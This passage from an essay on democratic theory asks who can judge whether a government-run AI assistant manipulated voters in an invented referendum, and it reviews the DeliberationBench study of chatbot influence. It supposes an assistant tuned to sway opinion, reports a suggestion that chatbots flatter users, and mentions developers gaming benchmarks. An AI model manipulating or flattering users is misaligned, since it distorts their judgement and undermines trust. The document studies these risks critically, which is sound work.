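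Each method has weaknesses. People may misreport their reasons, new facts may simply draw attention to one side of an issue, and well-informed people differ from others in many ways besides knowledge. McCoy therefore puts more trust in results that several methods support. But all three methods detect mistakes, and a mistaken voter may have fooled herself, so attributing the mistake to somebody's manipulation requires identifying the mechanism that produced it.

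Because of Mannheim's problem, the engineer must apply the same standard to both sides. She should ask the assistant the same questions about the opposition's proposals and examine opposition newspapers just as closely, even if she ends up finding one side more guilty than the other.

Finally, the critic must say what result would prove her wrong. McCoy objects that Lukács's theory is hard to refute because nothing workers actually think can count against it. Habermas and Geuss's condition requires the engineer to commit in advance, for example by agreeing to accept the majority's view if balanced answers lower support by less than five points.

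These demands need not favour the worst rulers, who can destroy records and arrest researchers. Jailing editors is itself evidence of a mechanism for manipulating opinion, and a ruler who does it cannot complain that critics lack figures he has prevented them from collecting. Critics may therefore refuse to treat his 90% approval as a mandate.

### What a fairly good test gets wrong

Even a careful judge makes mistakes, and the harm they do depends partly on how common manipulation is. Suppose that manipulation produced 10% of approvals, and that a test is right 80% of the time for manipulated and genuine approvals alike. Out of 1,000 approvals, 100 are manipulated and 900 are genuine. The test correctly flags 80 of the 100, but it also flags 180 of the 900. Only 80 of the 260 flagged approvals, or about 31%, resulted from manipulation. The other 180 were genuine, and a judge who relied on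 the test would dismiss them.

If half of all approvals were manipulated, the same test would be correct for 80% of the people it flagged. To match that when only 10% are manipulated, it would have to be correct in about 97% of all cases. Such judgements are rarely that reliable. Even the clinicians who assessed chatbot answers for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

Suppose an official uses the test to strike out votes. Of 1,000 voters, 550 approved the extension and 450 opposed it. If 10% of the approvals were manipulated, striking out those 55 would leave the extension ahead by 495 to 450. But the test flags 143 of the 550 approvals, and striking those out leaves the extension behind by 407 to 450. The official has reversed the result mostly by discarding genuine votes.

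Applying the test to both sides removes much of this error. If none of the 450 opponents was manipulated, the test still wrongly flags 90 of them, and excluding those 90 leaves the extension ahead by 407 to 360. Testing only the side one dislikes is therefore unfair and can also give the wrong winner.

Striking out votes is a poor remedy anyway, because it ignores what the manipulated voters would otherwise have done. If all 55 would have opposed the extension, it would have lost 495 to 505. The official needs an estimate of the total effect, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

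A test that is too weak to judge individuals can still help estimate the share of approvals that were manipulated. If that share is *p*, a test that flags 80% of manipulated approvals and 20% of genuine ones will flag 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, of all approvals. A judge who sees it flag 26% can calculate that *p* is 10%. But she has to know the error rates well. If the test wrongly flags 24% of genuine approvals instead of 20%, the same result implies that only about 3.6% were manipulated. To measure the error rates, researchers would need people whose history they know, such as volunteers they had randomly assigned to receive slanted or balanced answers.

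### Voters, courts, regulators and developers

Voters have the strongest claim to judge, once someone has told them what happened. They know what they care about and what else influenced them, and they have to live under the emergency powers. If they judge wrongly, they can change their answer at the next vote. But people do not always know what changed their minds, and most dislike admitting that a machine fooled them.

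The first vote may also affect the second. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A voter who approved the extension with some doubts may feel surer a month later partly because she voted for it. If so, her reflective endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks. Telling a sample of users how the designers chose the 90% figure would show the effect of the disclosure, but not whether the earlier vote had already strengthened people's views. Kanwal and Tran also point out that how researchers ask about preferences helps shape them, so both campaigns should agree on the wording.

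Courts, unlike voters, can force the company to hand over its records and question its staff under oath. Judges publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. Judges know little about persuasion, but they can hear experts from both sides. Their independence varies, since politicians appoint many of them, and nobody can appeal the highest court's rulings. The Venice Commission's worry about a court that picks out an election and annuls it also applies here. Courts are best at deciding whether someone broke a rule that existed before the vote, and they have no special ability to decide whether a voter's belief is really her own.

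A regulator could act earlier, by testing the assistant every week of the campaign and ordering corrections while voters still had time to read them. This is much better than cancelling a result. It can also employ people who understand the technology. But ministers often choose a regulator's leaders and set its budget, and in the invented case they also run the assistant, so the regulator would have to investigate the people who fund it.

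The rules a regulator enforces matter as much as its independence. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. To apply this ban, a regulator must at least identify a technique and an effect. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only neutral language models, and the order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts them. Many Americans would call this definition of neutrality partisan. A regulator that polices bias needs a standard that the government's opponents could also accept, and people must be able to challenge its decisions in court.

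AI developers know the most about how a model influences its users' beliefs. They hold the records of how they trained it, they can see what it told users, and they can run experiments on its answers that outsiders cannot. They also have the clearest conflict of interest, because they could lose customers or be sued if the model were found to have manipulated people. Users cannot vote them out, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the people who objected had no formal appeal and had to protest in public.

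Kanwal and Tran want developers to take on more of this work. They argue that AI systems inevitably help to form people's preferences, so it makes little sense to treat those preferences as fixed targets. They think we should instead govern how the systems change what people want, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the changes do not come from manipulation. They are right that a company cannot avoid influencing its users by promising to give them what they want. But somebody would have to decide which changes count as healthy, and developers are bad judges of this for the same reasons that they are good witnesses. If the company decides, it certifies its own influence, which is the arrangement that Aytac and Rossi criticised in governments.

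### Asking a random sample to think it over

A panel of randomly chosen citizens avoids some of these conflicts. Nobody appoints its members for their views, and they have no office to protect. Choosing them by lot also partly answers Dahl's question about who would select the guardians. The panel members start out knowing no more than other voters, so the organisers have to inform them.

In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed a version of this idea called deliberative polling. Organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public on some policies. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they retake the survey. The change in their answers is meant to show how public opinion would move if everyone had the time and information to consider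 the policies properly.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used such polls in *DeliberationBench* to assess the influence of chatbots. Judging that influence directly would require agreement on which opinions people ought to hold, so they suggested asking instead whether chatbots move people in the same direction as deliberation does. People who disagree about taxes might still accept a discussion with balanced materials as a fair way to change someone's mind.

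The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with the model. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss their topic. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could see whether just using a chatbot, or answering the questions twice, changed people's views.

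*DeliberationBench* reports that the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone in the policy conversations, only to keep their name and maker hidden. Participants spent about ten minutes on these conversations, and 44% said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people seldom give exactly the same answer twice.

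The chatbots tended to move support for a proposal in the same direction that deliberation had. This association would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02 for the general questions and 0.01 for those about chatbots). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among the people who had talked about travel.

The chatbots reproduced only some of the effects of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points, but conversations with chatbots left it almost unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users where a human opponent would challenge them, but did not test this explanation.

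The six models influenced participants in much the same way, though participants liked some far better than others. They rated DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most measures. A user's opinion of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how it affects her other opinions.

These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. They do not rule out manipulation by the assistant in the invented case, whose designers may have chosen answers for their effect. Chatbots and deliberative polls could also share a bias towards the views of the well educated, because experts help choose what poll participants read and models learn from a great deal of expert writing. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no briefing is completely free of bias, and they note that their evidence is entirely American and that old polls go out of date.

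They warn developers not to train models to match the polls, because a company could do that by copying the usual direction of change without giving users better reasons. A chatbot may also sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll did, so a difference between their results is a reason to investigate. They consider a difference especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model.

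Investigators could use the method on the referendum by holding a deliberative poll on the emergency powers and separately measuring how the assistant changes users' views. Suppose deliberation lowers support by four points and the assistant raises it by six. Investigators would then have a reason to examine the assistant, though not proof of manipulation, and they might find the mechanism in the company's records. If both raise support, the critics have a weaker case.

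### Lafont against letting the panel decide

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting a deliberative poll replace a referendum, even if the poll shows what people think after careful discussion. A panel's members resemble the public before they meet, but not after several days of briefing and discussion, because the process is supposed to change their minds. The rest of the public still holds its earlier opinions, and Lafont thinks requiring it to accept the panel's view would be asking for blind deference.

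Panels rarely end in agreement, which weakens the defence that other citizens would have reached the same conclusion if they had taken part. If 60% of the members vote to end the emergency powers, a woman who stayed at home cannot tell whether she would have joined the 60% or the 40%. She did not choose the members, and she cannot remove them if they decide badly. Treating the panel's conclusion as hers would be the impersonation that Berlin warned against.

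Chance alone can easily move a 500-member panel's result four points away from what the whole public would have said after the same discussions, and a 100-member panel's result ten points away. A panel that split 52 to 48 therefore could not settle what the public would think, even if its briefing had been perfect.

Defenders can also point out that we let twelve jurors send someone to prison. But a jury usually decides only whether one person broke a law that voters can change through their representatives. A citizens' panel could have a similarly limited job, such as deciding whether the assistant's answers were slanted badly enough to justify a new vote. That is partly a moral judgement, and a random group of citizens is at least as well qualified to make it as an engineer. Voters would still decide on the extension itself.

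Lafont would keep panels because she thinks they can draw attention to objections that the majority has ignored and oblige officials to answer them. Ireland has used one in roughly this way. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which they had no power to change themselves. After a long public argument, 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

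Ireland had free newspapers that reported the assembly's work. In a country where ministers control the news, most people might never hear what a panel had concluded, and its members might be the only citizens who had listened to both sides. Lafont's objection is hardest to accept there, because waiting for a wider debate may mean waiting for the ministers to allow one. The panel's findings would be valuable evidence for the opposition, at home or abroad, but its members would have no better right than Lenin's party to govern people who had not heard those findings.
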